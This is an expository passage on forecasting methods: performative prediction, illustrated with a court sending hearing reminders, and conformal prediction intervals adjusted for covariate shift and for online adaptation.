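The use of a forecast can itself change the population. Suppose a court sends more reminders to groups with higher forecasts, so that a group with forecast f fails to appear at a rate of

0.6 − 0.5f.

Before the court acts on any forecast, the rate is 0.60, and a model trained on those cases correctly forecasts 0.60. The court then sends many reminders and the rate falls to 0.30. If the court retrains the model on the new outcomes, the forecast falls to 0.30, the court sends fewer reminders, and the rate rises to 0.45. Further retraining gives rates of 0.375, 0.4125 and so on, approaching 0.40, where the forecast equals the resulting rate.

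Juan Perdomo and colleagues named this problem performative prediction in 2020 and called a model stable if it is the best one for the data its own use produces. They proved that repeated retraining converges to a stable model if the loss function is well behaved and the population does not react too strongly. In the example, each retraining halves the distance from 0.40. If the rate fell by more than one point for every point added to the forecast, each correction would overshoot by more than the last.

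A stable forecast does not always have the smallest error. The stable forecast of 0.40 has an expected squared error of 0.2400, while a forecast of 0.425 has one of 0.2388. The higher forecast leads to more reminders, which lower the failure rate to 0.3875 and make the outcomes slightly less variable. This drop in variance is larger than the squared bias that the higher forecast introduces.

If reminders prompted by the forecasts lead more people to attend their hearings, a forecast of 0.60 for missing a hearing may be too high. The court presumably wants better attendance, but a test on older cases would not have revealed the change, since nobody had used the forecasts when those cases occurred. Detention raises the separate problem of selective labels.

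### Prediction intervals after a shift

Conformal intervals lose their guarantee if the new case is not exchangeable with the calibration cases. In the X² example, the 90% intervals calibrated on (0, 1) contain the response only 45% of the time if X is later uniform on (0, 2).

*Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift* gives a method that restores marginal coverage when the forecaster knows the density ratio w. The forecaster weights each calibration residual in proportion to w at its predictor value, and includes a weight for the new case in the total. The half-width is the smallest residual at which the weights of all residuals up to that size reach 90% of the total. Suppose X now has density 3x² on (0, 1). The old half-width of 0.119 would cover 85.7% of responses. In a large sample, the weighted method widens it to 0.133 and restores 90% coverage. The interval becomes infinite if the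 new case has more than 10% of the total weight, which happens where old data are scarce. Where there are no old data, the density ratio is undefined.

When the response changes, old residuals may be wrong at every predictor value. Isaac Gibbs and Emmanuel Candès proposed in 2021 that forecasters adjust the intervals as outcomes arrive. Let a(t) be the miss rate the forecaster aims for at time t, and let miss(t) be 1 if the interval missed and 0 if it did not. For a long-run miss rate of 10%, she sets

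a(t+1) = a(t) + g(0.10 − miss(t)),

where g controls the size of the adjustment. With g = 0.05, a miss lowers the next target by 4.5 percentage points and so widens the interval, while a success raises the target by half a point. If a starts at 0.10, the share of misses over 1,000 periods is certain to lie within 1.9 points of 10%, whatever the data do.

This holds without stationarity, independence or a correct model because it follows from the adjustments alone. If the target falls below zero, the method uses an infinite interval, which cannot miss, and if it rises above one, an empty interval, which always misses. The method can therefore miss several times in a row after a location shift and compensate later with very wide intervals. It also needs to observe outcomes promptly, so it suits daily returns better than court hearings that are months away.
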